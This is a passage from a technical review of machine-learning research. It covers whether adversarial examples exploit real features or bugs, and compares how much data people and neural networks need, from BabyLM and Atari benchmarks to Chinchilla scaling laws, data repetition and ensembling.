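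The formal definition held up less well in the discussion. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) built a feature that counts as useful and non-robust simply by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. Nakkiran objected that by this definition every dataset has non-robust features. The original team agreed that the definition was too loose but argued that their experiments did not have this problem. If networks relied on mixtures like Goh's, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the shifted-label set would have failed on normal pictures.

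### Fragments of meaningful patterns

Non-robust features might be oddities of a dataset, such as a faint trace left by a particular camera, or small parts of things that people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many are of the second kind. For instance, a network might detect the texture of a dog's nose. The texture is part of the dog and a good clue, but a tiny change to the pixels can imitate or erase it.

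To test this, they trained a network on a random-label set, from which it should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested it on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have done no better than guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on four robustified versions of that dataset.

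Because of the leakage Goh had found, Springer and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained on shifted labels. On CIFAR-10 this network scored 11.1% to 14.3%, barely better than guessing. On the nine ImageNet classes it scored 21.8% to 24.4%, compared with about 11% for guessing. Any robust features it had learned should have lowered its score, so the team treats these figures as a minimum for what the entangled features contribute.

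They also reasoned that if robust features are more widely shared between networks than non-robust ones, adversarial examples made with a slightly robust network should fool other networks more often. These examples did, especially when the aim was to produce one particular wrong answer. The most effective examples came from a network trained to resist only very small perturbations.

This account makes adversarial examples less mysterious, because the patterns behind some of them would belong to the object. But the test depends on the robustified pictures being free of non-robust features, and more recent work casts doubt on that.

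### Other ways of learning

The networks in all these experiments learned from labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They used three label-free methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

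They trained networks with each method on a robustified set and on a non-robust set like Ilyas's control set. Then they froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to its features. To make the methods comparable, they divided each score by the same method's score with normal pictures. In the worst case across methods on CIFAR-10, the robust features retained 79% of normal performance and the non-robust features 31%. With 200 classes of small ImageNet pictures, the figures were 67% and 13%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

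Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not really useful, but more like shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This is partly a disagreement about the word "useful". Ilyas and colleagues meant that a feature predicts the label, and the new experiments don't contradict their claim that non-robust features do. The other methods might also do badly for the simpler reason that training without labels doesn't specifically reward a network for finding faint patterns that predict them, and contrastive learning deliberately distorts pictures in ways that could erase such patterns. Still, the results make it harder to argue that non-robust features are basic facts about what a deer looks like, which any good learner would discover.

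The same team retested the robustified training set with AutoAttack, a stricter evaluation that combines several attacks. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, a network trained on the set with labels reached 12.37% accuracy in one test, and a network trained by contrastive learning reached 0.23%. Ilyas's finding that robust features alone can produce a robust network therefore holds only weakly, and mainly for learning from labels.

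### Features and bugs in the same attack

There was already good evidence for both feature-based adversarial examples and bugs, but nobody had measured how common each kind is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) adapted Nakkiran's method to do this. They attacked one network and showed the original and altered pictures to four others that differed only in their random seed. Their measure compares the change in the four networks' average answer with the difference between their average answers to normal pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack altered a real feature of the data, while a value near 0 means it found a bug.

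The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with L∞ limits. An adversarial example counts as a bug when the measure is below 0.1. Accuracy is the attacked network's accuracy under the attack.

| Network | Limit | Accuracy | Successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
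| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The weakest attacks relied mostly on bugs, while stronger ones relied almost entirely on features. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the one researchers most often use for CIFAR-10, bugs made up a negligible share of the successful attacks on the ordinary network. Nakkiran was right that bugs are abundant, but attacks at this limit can succeed without them.

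Attacks that exploited bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues altered the pictures at random with flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The attacked network then returned to the right answer for 85.7% of the pictures made to exploit bugs, but for only 4.5% of those from a standard attack.

The two weaknesses also respond to different treatments. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the parameters shift slightly. With perturbations limited to 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it left the real features as fragile as before. The average L2 perturbation needed to alter one stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

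Crawford and colleagues also repeated Ilyas's main experiments. Networks trained on the random-label and shifted-label sets scored 62.0% and 33.4% on normal pictures, which supports the central finding. A network trained on the robustified set did less well, with an accuracy of 42.2% under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks on it at 8/255 altered features, which suggests that the robustified pictures still contained non-robust features. The team's explanation is that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, as Springer and colleagues had proposed. If so, the robustified pictures in Springer's test probably contained non-robust features too, which makes that test weaker evidence for the idea than it first seemed.

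The measure assumes that networks trained with different seeds learn the same features. D'Amour and colleagues found that such networks can behave quite differently on unusual pictures, and the measure would classify a real feature as a bug if only one network in five had learned it. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for some network designs and datasets, and think features and bugs probably lie on a continuum. They tested only CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers.

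### Robust accuracy today

Without an attack, the best networks classify nearly all CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that got about 94% of the normal test pictures right and about 74% after AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. The 74% was then a record by about three points, and newer networks may have improved on it. Crawford's adversarially trained network, which was not meant to set a record, scored 87.8% without an attack and 61.6% under a somewhat weaker attack.

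Bartoldson's team showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled its best network. From this small test, the team estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would level off near 90%, about 16 points above the network's. A score of 100% is not a sensible target, because some of the attacks had changed these very small pictures so much that they no longer clearly showed the original object. The team predicted that larger networks and more data would close the gap with people only slowly, and would take an impractical amount of computing.

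These scores apply only to perturbations within the chosen limit. When Crawford and colleagues doubled the limit from 8/255 to 16/255, their adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 14.2%. Engstrom and colleagues had already agreed in 2019 that such perturbations are a very small part of what a network should withstand. Language models are also still vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

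## How much data people and networks need

Researchers usually judge a network's data efficiency against a person's, but a fair comparison is hard. Developers know roughly how much data they used to train a network, but nobody records everything a child sees and hears. An adult learning a new task also brings decades of experience. People clearly need less data than networks over a lifetime, but it is less clear how much extra data each needs to learn one new task.

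### Counting words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child who grows up with little talk around them might hear a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words.

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text has about four tokens for every three words, a difference small enough to ignore here. Frank compared his estimates with 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and a trillion for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022.

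Published estimates of the gap between people and networks vary from a thousandfold to a millionfold, mostly because they compare different people with different models. The table gives the ratio for several pairs.

| Person | Words | Model | Tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 2,500 |
| Child of 5 who hears a lot of talk | 60 million | GPT-3 | 500 billion | 8,300 |
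| Child of 13 | 100 million | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 14,000 |
| Child of 5 who hears little talk | 6 million | Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 170,000 |
| Adult | 200 million | Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
| Adult | 200 million | A very large current model | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Frank's main estimate, a gap of four or five orders of magnitude, compares children with GPT-3 and Chinchilla. For well-read adults, he puts the gap at three or more orders of magnitude. The row for a 13-year-old follows BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on little text. Its website gives the size of Chinchilla's corpus as 1.4 trillion words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on the contest's first round, puts the gap at three or four orders of magnitude. If a child receives 100 million words, that gap implies models trained on 100 billion to a trillion words.

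The largest estimate comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes that people hear and read 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 210 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. He puts the training data of the strongest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. Leading developers mostly keep their training totals secret, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3, an open model from 2025, which gives a ratio of 180,000.

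The ratio has grown since 2020 because developers added data, not because networks became worse at learning. It measures how much text a model received, which may be far more than it needed to learn a language. These models also learned law, programming and dozens of languages from the same text. A fairer test would be to train a network on only as much language as a child receives and measure what it learns.

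### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM competition has run that test since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. They may use the organisers' corpus or their own. About 28 million words of the organisers' corpus come from transcripts of speech to children, and most of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English.

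The first round drew more than 30 entries. The tests covered grammar, practical language tasks and generalisation. The winners used LTG-BERT, a variant of BERT, and outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Other entries did well by training on shorter stretches of text or by having a new model learn from one that was already trained. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which usually means starting with simple text and moving to harder text, but it seldom helped much.

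So a network doesn't need trillions of words to do well on tests of this kind. Beating a large model doesn't mean matching a person, though, because the report on the first round also says that large models still fell short of people on many evaluations. Frank's comparison was about a different ability. Even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, but he thought that models trained on human-sized amounts of text showed no in-context learning. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, still describe in-context learning as difficult to achieve in models of this size.

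The budget limits how much text a model has, but the model can train on the same text many times. After the 2024 round, the organisers concluded that entries using more computing power tended to do better. They thought hundreds of passes over the same text were an implausible model of childhood, so they set a limit of ten. An entry in the main track can therefore still process a billion words, ten times what a 13-year-old has heard.

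Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries beat the best methods of earlier years under the new limit. New architectures and training objectives did best, and scores did not depend on computing power alone. This suggests that part of the gap arose because developers with plenty of text had little reason to use it efficiently.

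Frank proposed three explanations for children's data efficiency: knowledge or constraints present from birth, rich sensory experience, and conversation with people who adapt what they say. BabyLM entries have tried simple versions of the last two. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry trained on pictures with text beat the organisers' baseline models, and no entry that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the best entries in the main track. These are weak tests of Frank's ideas, because few teams entered either track and captioned photographs provide much less sensory experience than a child gets from handling objects. The fourth round, with a workshop planned for October 2026, adds Dutch and Chinese.

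### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because a person and a program can practise for the same length of time. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN program learned to play 49 Atari games by trial and reward. It trained on 200 million screen frames per game, or about 924 hours of play. The professional tester who set the human scores had practised each game for about two hours.

Atari 100k, a benchmark from 2020, gives programs a similar amount of practice. As *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes it, a program may interact with each of 26 games 100,000 times, which takes 1.85 hours in real time. The usual scale sets random play at 0% and the human score at 100%:

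normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

The first program tested this way averaged 33%. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 averaged 243%, with a median of 129%. It learned a model of each game, a network that predicts what will follow from a move, and used it to search ahead before acting. It also learned more by revisiting old play. The program began each game with no prior experience of any kind, so its result is strong evidence against the claim that networks always need vastly more practice than people.

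However, the average is misleading because a few very high scores can dominate it. *Simulus* (2025) presents a later program that averaged 164.5%. The table shows six of its 26 games.

| Game | Random | Person | Simulus | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 93.5 | 778% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 148.9 | 511% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 1,822.8 | 308% |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 347.1 | 45% |
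| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 687.2 | 7% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 102.4 | 6% |

EfficientZero V2's results were also uneven. It beat the human score in 15 games, but in Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored about 100 points while the human scored 69,571. The programs tend to win at fast games that award points often, but they do badly when a player must explore a maze or carry out a long plan before earning much.

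Newer programs have not removed this weakness. TWISTER, introduced in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), had a mean score of 162% but a median of 77%. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% and a median of 71.3%. Neither program used the search that EfficientZero V2 used. The best program in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scored 1,204.5 in Alien, only about 15% of the way from random play to the human score.

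Evidence for the human side of the comparison is also limited. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores, which still come from the 2015 study. Many programs also practise inside the model they have learned, so two hours of real play can support far more hours of simulated play. People also rehearse mentally, and there is no agreed way to count either kind of practice as data.

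### Hiding what players already know

A person who has never played the video game Alien still knows something about monsters and corridors. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much such knowledge helps.

Researchers built a small game in which a robot had to reach a princess. Nobody told the players the goal or which figure they controlled. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 keyboard inputs. The researchers then changed the pictures so that ladders, enemies and platforms no longer looked like what they were. Another 40 people needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs to finish this version. A reinforcement-learning program designed to seek out unfamiliar situations needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

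The researchers then made a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy. For each version, they recruited 120 people who had not played any of the others. The rules and the shortest route stayed the same in the versions below.

| What the researchers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
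| Objects had misleading appearances | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual knowledge of objects became useless | 20 minutes | 40 |

General assumptions helped more than specific ones. Players saved more time by knowing that things that stand out are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike, than by knowing what a key is for. The assumption that things that look alike behave alike is close to Shanahan and Mitchell's idea of abstraction, because a player who has climbed one ladder notices what another has in common with it and expects to be able to climb that one too.

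Prior knowledge can also mislead people, much as shortcuts mislead networks. In one version of the game, the enemy and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and the ladder looked like fire. Players took longer on this version than on one where the same objects were plain blocks.

Prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap. In the small game, players made a little over 3,000 inputs a minute. At that rate, the 20 minutes people took on the hardest version of the larger game comes to roughly 65,000 inputs, about 60 times fewer than the program needed for a much easier game. Dubey and colleagues considered the larger game too big for such programs to solve at all. People playing the hardest version still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left, so the remaining gap may reflect other knowledge as well as better learning. Many people gave up on that version before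 finishing, so 20 minutes may be too low an estimate. The program dates from 2017, and later ones, such as EfficientZero V2, learn from much less play.

### Pictures in childhood

Networks trained on very large collections of images can now match or beat people at recognising distorted pictures, as the LAION-C results showed. People might have acquired this ability the same way, by seeing an enormous number of images. If so, young children should be much less robust than adults.

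*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Some saw photographs covered in black and white specks, and others saw ones with warped outlines. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories. The youngest children recognised fewer objects even in clear pictures, partly because they did badly on a few categories such as clocks. But as the distortion increased, their accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as adults' accuracy did. They also did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

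To compare amounts of data, the researchers had to decide what counts as one picture in a child's life. Their highest estimate counts a new picture each time the eyes settle on something, roughly three times a second. By that count, a teenager of 13 to 15 has seen about 779 million pictures. The one network that was about as robust as these teenagers had processed 7.2 billion during training, counting repeats, which is nine times as many. The ratio rises to about 30 if a child sees one new picture a second, and to well over a thousand if a child sees one a minute.

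The networks needed more data than people did on most of these counts, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on what counts as one picture. Another network, trained on 14 million different images, was about as robust as a child of six or seven and, by one way of counting, had used as much data as such a child. The study has firmer evidence that children become robust early. After the age of nine, further years of seeing seemed to add little.

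### Thirty-six pictures of unfamiliar objects

*Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) examined how quickly people and networks learn something new from the same examples, which a lifetime comparison doesn't show. It used artificial three-dimensional objects that neither had seen before. A program generated them by loosely imitating biological development, which gave three families with a general resemblance but no simple rule to tell them apart.

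People and networks learned from the same 36 pictures, with feedback after each answer. After each pass through these pictures, they classified 51 new ones without feedback. They repeated this six times with different test pictures. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, as a rough stand-in for an adult's visual experience.

People reached 75.4% accuracy on the new pictures. Three older convolutional networks averaged 74.6% at their best point, and three newer networks averaged 83.1%. People and both groups of networks gained similar accuracy per training picture. So networks that already had some visual experience learned this task from as few examples as people did.

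The researchers did find a difference in how accuracy developed. They measured a generalisation lag, the average gap during learning between accuracy on training pictures and accuracy on new ones. It was 0.002 for people and ranged from 0.048 to 0.256 for the networks. People did about equally well on both kinds of picture throughout, while the networks became good at the training pictures first.

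By the second pass, both people and networks were already clearly better than chance on new pictures, so "slower to generalise" would be a slightly misleading summary. The networks' lag was large partly because they learned the training pictures so well. The newer networks reached 96.3% on them, compared with 79.0% for people. Memorising an example doesn't necessarily hurt performance on new ones, but the lag suggests that networks pick up details of particular pictures that people ignore, much as the Waterbirds network memorised its exceptions.

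Two choices in the analysis could also affect the result. The researchers excluded five of the 12 participants, one who began with above-chance accuracy and four who did not clearly learn, which raised the human average. Because some networks got worse near the end, they used each network's best test score, which raised the networks' scores. With only seven people and one set of objects, the experiment is little more than a useful counterexample to the idea that networks always need more examples.

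### Evolution and the senses

The ImageNet training in that experiment raises the question of what starting point is fair. Many researchers think it's unfair to compare an adult with an untrained network, because evolution and years of experience have prepared the adult to learn. On this view, pre-training on trillions of tokens does for a network what evolution and experience do for a person, and people look more efficient only because comparisons leave out their preparation.

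Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain anything like a pre-trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the strongest models take up terabytes. The actual size is smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, because the genome has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to store. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning, and that the brain still has to learn most of its connections within a lifetime.

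This is a good argument against inherited detailed knowledge but a weaker one against inherited priors, because a short rule can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a game screen has 100 places where something useful might be, and only five contain anything that stands out. A player who checks those five first can ignore the other 95. Such a rule would take very little room in a genome. In Dubey's experiment, assumptions of this kind mattered most, but the experiment can't show whether people inherit them or learn them as infants.

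The comparison also leaves out sensory data. A child sees and touches a cup as well as hearing its name. Patel estimates that all the senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far less than a current model's training text. Those who think the comparison is unfair estimate a much higher total, and argue that a child may receive more data than any language model.

Their sum starts with the eye. From recordings of guinea-pig retinas, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The two eyes see much the same scene, so together they might supply 12 million. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives

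12 million × 200 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

If a token of text carries about four bits of information, a corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On that assumption, the child has received 15 times as much through the eyes alone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a higher estimate in 2024, but he assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Koch's figure works out at about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth as much.

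At four bits a token, the child's visual data would equal 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than most of Patel's range. The two sides are evidently counting different things. Patel doesn't show his working, but one natural way to count gives a similar figure. A standard vision transformer divides a picture into 196 patches and treats each as a token. Someone who takes in one such picture a second would receive about 74 billion tokens in 18 years. The estimate from the retina includes everything the eye transmits, even when the scene doesn't change.

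Neither total measures how much a child can learn, because much of the data repeats, as the head-camera recordings of infants' meals showed. Seeing one cup from many angles may still teach a child a lot about cups, but repetition makes a count of bits a poor measure of experience. The same problem affects the argument that a child sees more than a model reads.

People blind from birth provide better evidence than either calculation. They lack vision, which supplies most of the raw sensory data, yet they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel concludes that the extra billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people intelligent. At the least, people don't need that much visual data. Touch, sound and movement could still matter a great deal, since children also learn about objects and space through them, and a small amount of the right data may be enough.

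He similarly says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because a child with signing parents may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

### The cost of each new skill

Patel argues that even if pre-training makes up for evolution and childhood, a pre-trained model still needs much more instruction and practice than an educated adult to learn its next skill. Developers pay hundreds of specialists to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. A person who can already program needs far less teaching to learn another programming language. In the reinforcement learning that follows the specialists' work, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

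This is Patel's strongest argument, because the people and models it compares both start with broad knowledge. But his evidence is mostly about what training data developers buy, and he cites no experiment that gave people and models the same lessons. A company that wants a model to handle even unusual documents reliably may buy far more examples than the model needs to learn the basics. Patel points out that waste on this scale can still be worth the money, since a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions.

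Pre-trained models can also learn some things from very little data. A language model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, with no further training. The networks that learned three families of objects from 36 pictures are another example, although that task was much simpler than most jobs. A model seems to need little data for a new skill when it can build the skill from what it has already learned, and much more otherwise. Nobody has measured where people and current models differ in this respect across a wide range of skills.

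In driving, the gap between people and networks depends on which experience is counted. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says that even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience are included, the self-driving companies Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles with its driving software switched on, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,800 times as much. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, which at the same speed is about 76 times as much, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

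These totals are miles driven, and the two companies may not have trained on all of them or needed to. The software also has to run on a computer inside the car, which limits the size of the network. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance, so this limit may explain some of the gap with the teenager.

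## Training runs that vary the amount of data

Training runs give firmer numbers than comparisons with people, which depend on rough guesses about what a person has seen and heard. Developers can train the same kind of network on one billion words, then two billion, then four billion, and measure how much it improves. Researchers fit a curve to such results, called a scaling law, and use it to estimate how much data a further improvement would take.

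### A formula for the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A language model predicts the next token, and its loss on each token is the same logarithmic loss that classifiers use. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.135 would have a loss of 2.0. The formula is

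L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

The constants DeepMind first published for its scaling formula were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data for 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the coloured dots in a chart and fitted the formula again.

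| Constant | Original fit | Refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their program had stopped too early in its search for the best constants. The refitted constants also imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's general advice on dividing computing power between model size and data held up under various changes to the analysis.

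Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, its predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

More data can reduce only the last term. Halving that term requires increasing D by a factor of 2^(1/β), or about 6.7. Chinchilla would therefore need 9.3 trillion tokens to halve it once, which would lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.936, and 62 trillion to halve it again. With the original constants, each halving takes about 11 times as much data, or 12 if β is rounded to 0.28.

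### Whether size can replace data

Larger networks learn more from each token, so a developer who is short of data could train a larger network instead. According to the formula, this can save only a limited amount of data.

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in N would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in D. That happens when

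α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term. With unlimited parameters, the size term would fall to zero, and the data term could grow to 1 + β/α times its old value without raising the total loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data could shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Enlarging the network can reduce the data needed for the same loss by at most a factor of about 8.5 with the original constants, or 7.1 with the refitted ones. Moving the two refitted exponents up or down by one standard error each gives limits between 6.4 and 8.0. Much of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in size. With the refitted constants, a network ten times larger than the optimum needs 3.5 times less data, and one a hundred times larger needs 5.3 times less.

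In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds the limit to ten. He argues that if networks need thousands of times more data than people do, size can't make up the difference. He is responding to the view that the brain learns from less data because its roughly 100 trillion synapses outnumber the parameters of any current model. He adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true of constants near the fitted ones, but if both exponents were 0.1, the limit would be 1,024.

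The argument also depends on using the formula far outside the range where it fits well. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded from their main fit five runs in which the networks had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some of these networks had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar computing power. A network of unlimited size trained on limited data would be a far more extreme case.

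The formula also assumes that size and data act independently, so that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on a collection of 404 training runs and found that extra data helped large networks more. The formula's errors reached several percent where size and data were most out of balance. In their corrected version, the sum of the size and data terms is raised to a power k before E is added:

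L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This doesn't remove the limit, because the power k cancels out at equal loss, leaving the same expression for the saving with newly fitted exponents. If extra data helps large networks more than small ones, size is probably a slightly poorer substitute for data than the original formula implies.

These limits apply to one kind of network, trained in one way on tokens it sees only once. A different way of learning could have a different curve, and Patel concludes that human learning does.

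### Repeated passes

A developer with too little text can train a model on it several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four passes worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of fresh text, and that further passes soon added little.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated data more closely, using networks of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes. Suppose a network that makes four passes over 1 billion tokens performs as well as one that makes a single pass over 3 billion. Its 3 billion repeated tokens improved it as much as 2 billion fresh ones would have, so each was worth two thirds of a fresh token. In the actual runs, the tokens of a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half that of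 a fresh token after four or five passes in networks trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

They also compared each repeated run with one that used the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = extra passes ÷ (different tokens per parameter)

When a network with 30 million parameters makes five passes over 300 million tokens, four of the passes are extra and there are ten unique tokens per parameter. So z is 4/10, or 0.4, and the fitted penalty for repetition is 0.008 bits per byte of text. A network with 300 million parameters has only one unique token per parameter, so z is 4 and the penalty is 0.089. Larger networks therefore tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong trained networks on a fixed 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters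 to 4 at 2 billion.

The order of the text matters too. Training on one part several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the network trained on every token the same number of times.

Chai and Xiong predicted that a network trained on 500 million different tokens would reach its lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the data. Using more computing power than that, for either a larger network or more passes, made the network worse. But they used the same training settings throughout, and other researchers have found that different settings change this limit.

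### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text if computing power were unlimited. With ordinary training, too many passes over the data or too many parameters led to overfitting. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, although the Chinchilla formula predicts that a larger network is always better.

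The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise details. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger networks again did better than smaller ones, and the gap between the loss and its estimated limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that more repetition requires much higher weight decay, especially in small networks.

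Kim and colleagues then trained several networks separately and averaged their outputs, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The table shows each method's estimated limit and, in the last column, how much more data ordinary training would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data needed by ordinary training |
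|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, one network of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited number of networks, each of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because nobody can train infinitely large networks or infinitely many of them. The largest savings that Kim and colleagues measured were a factor of 2.09 for one network with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for an ensemble of five such networks. These savings can't be multiplied by the sevenfold saving from size, because they already include the benefit of larger networks.

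Ensembles may help because text, like a photograph, contains several features that would each be enough to make the same prediction. A single network tends to learn one of them, much as Shah's networks ignored every complex feature once they had learned a simple one. Separately trained networks may learn different features, so an ensemble can use more of them. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that the loss that adding more networks could still remove is roughly inversely proportional to the number of networks, so going from one network to two brings about half of the possible gain.

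An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but distilling it into one network keeps most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks to generate text, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter network on that text and the original training text. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

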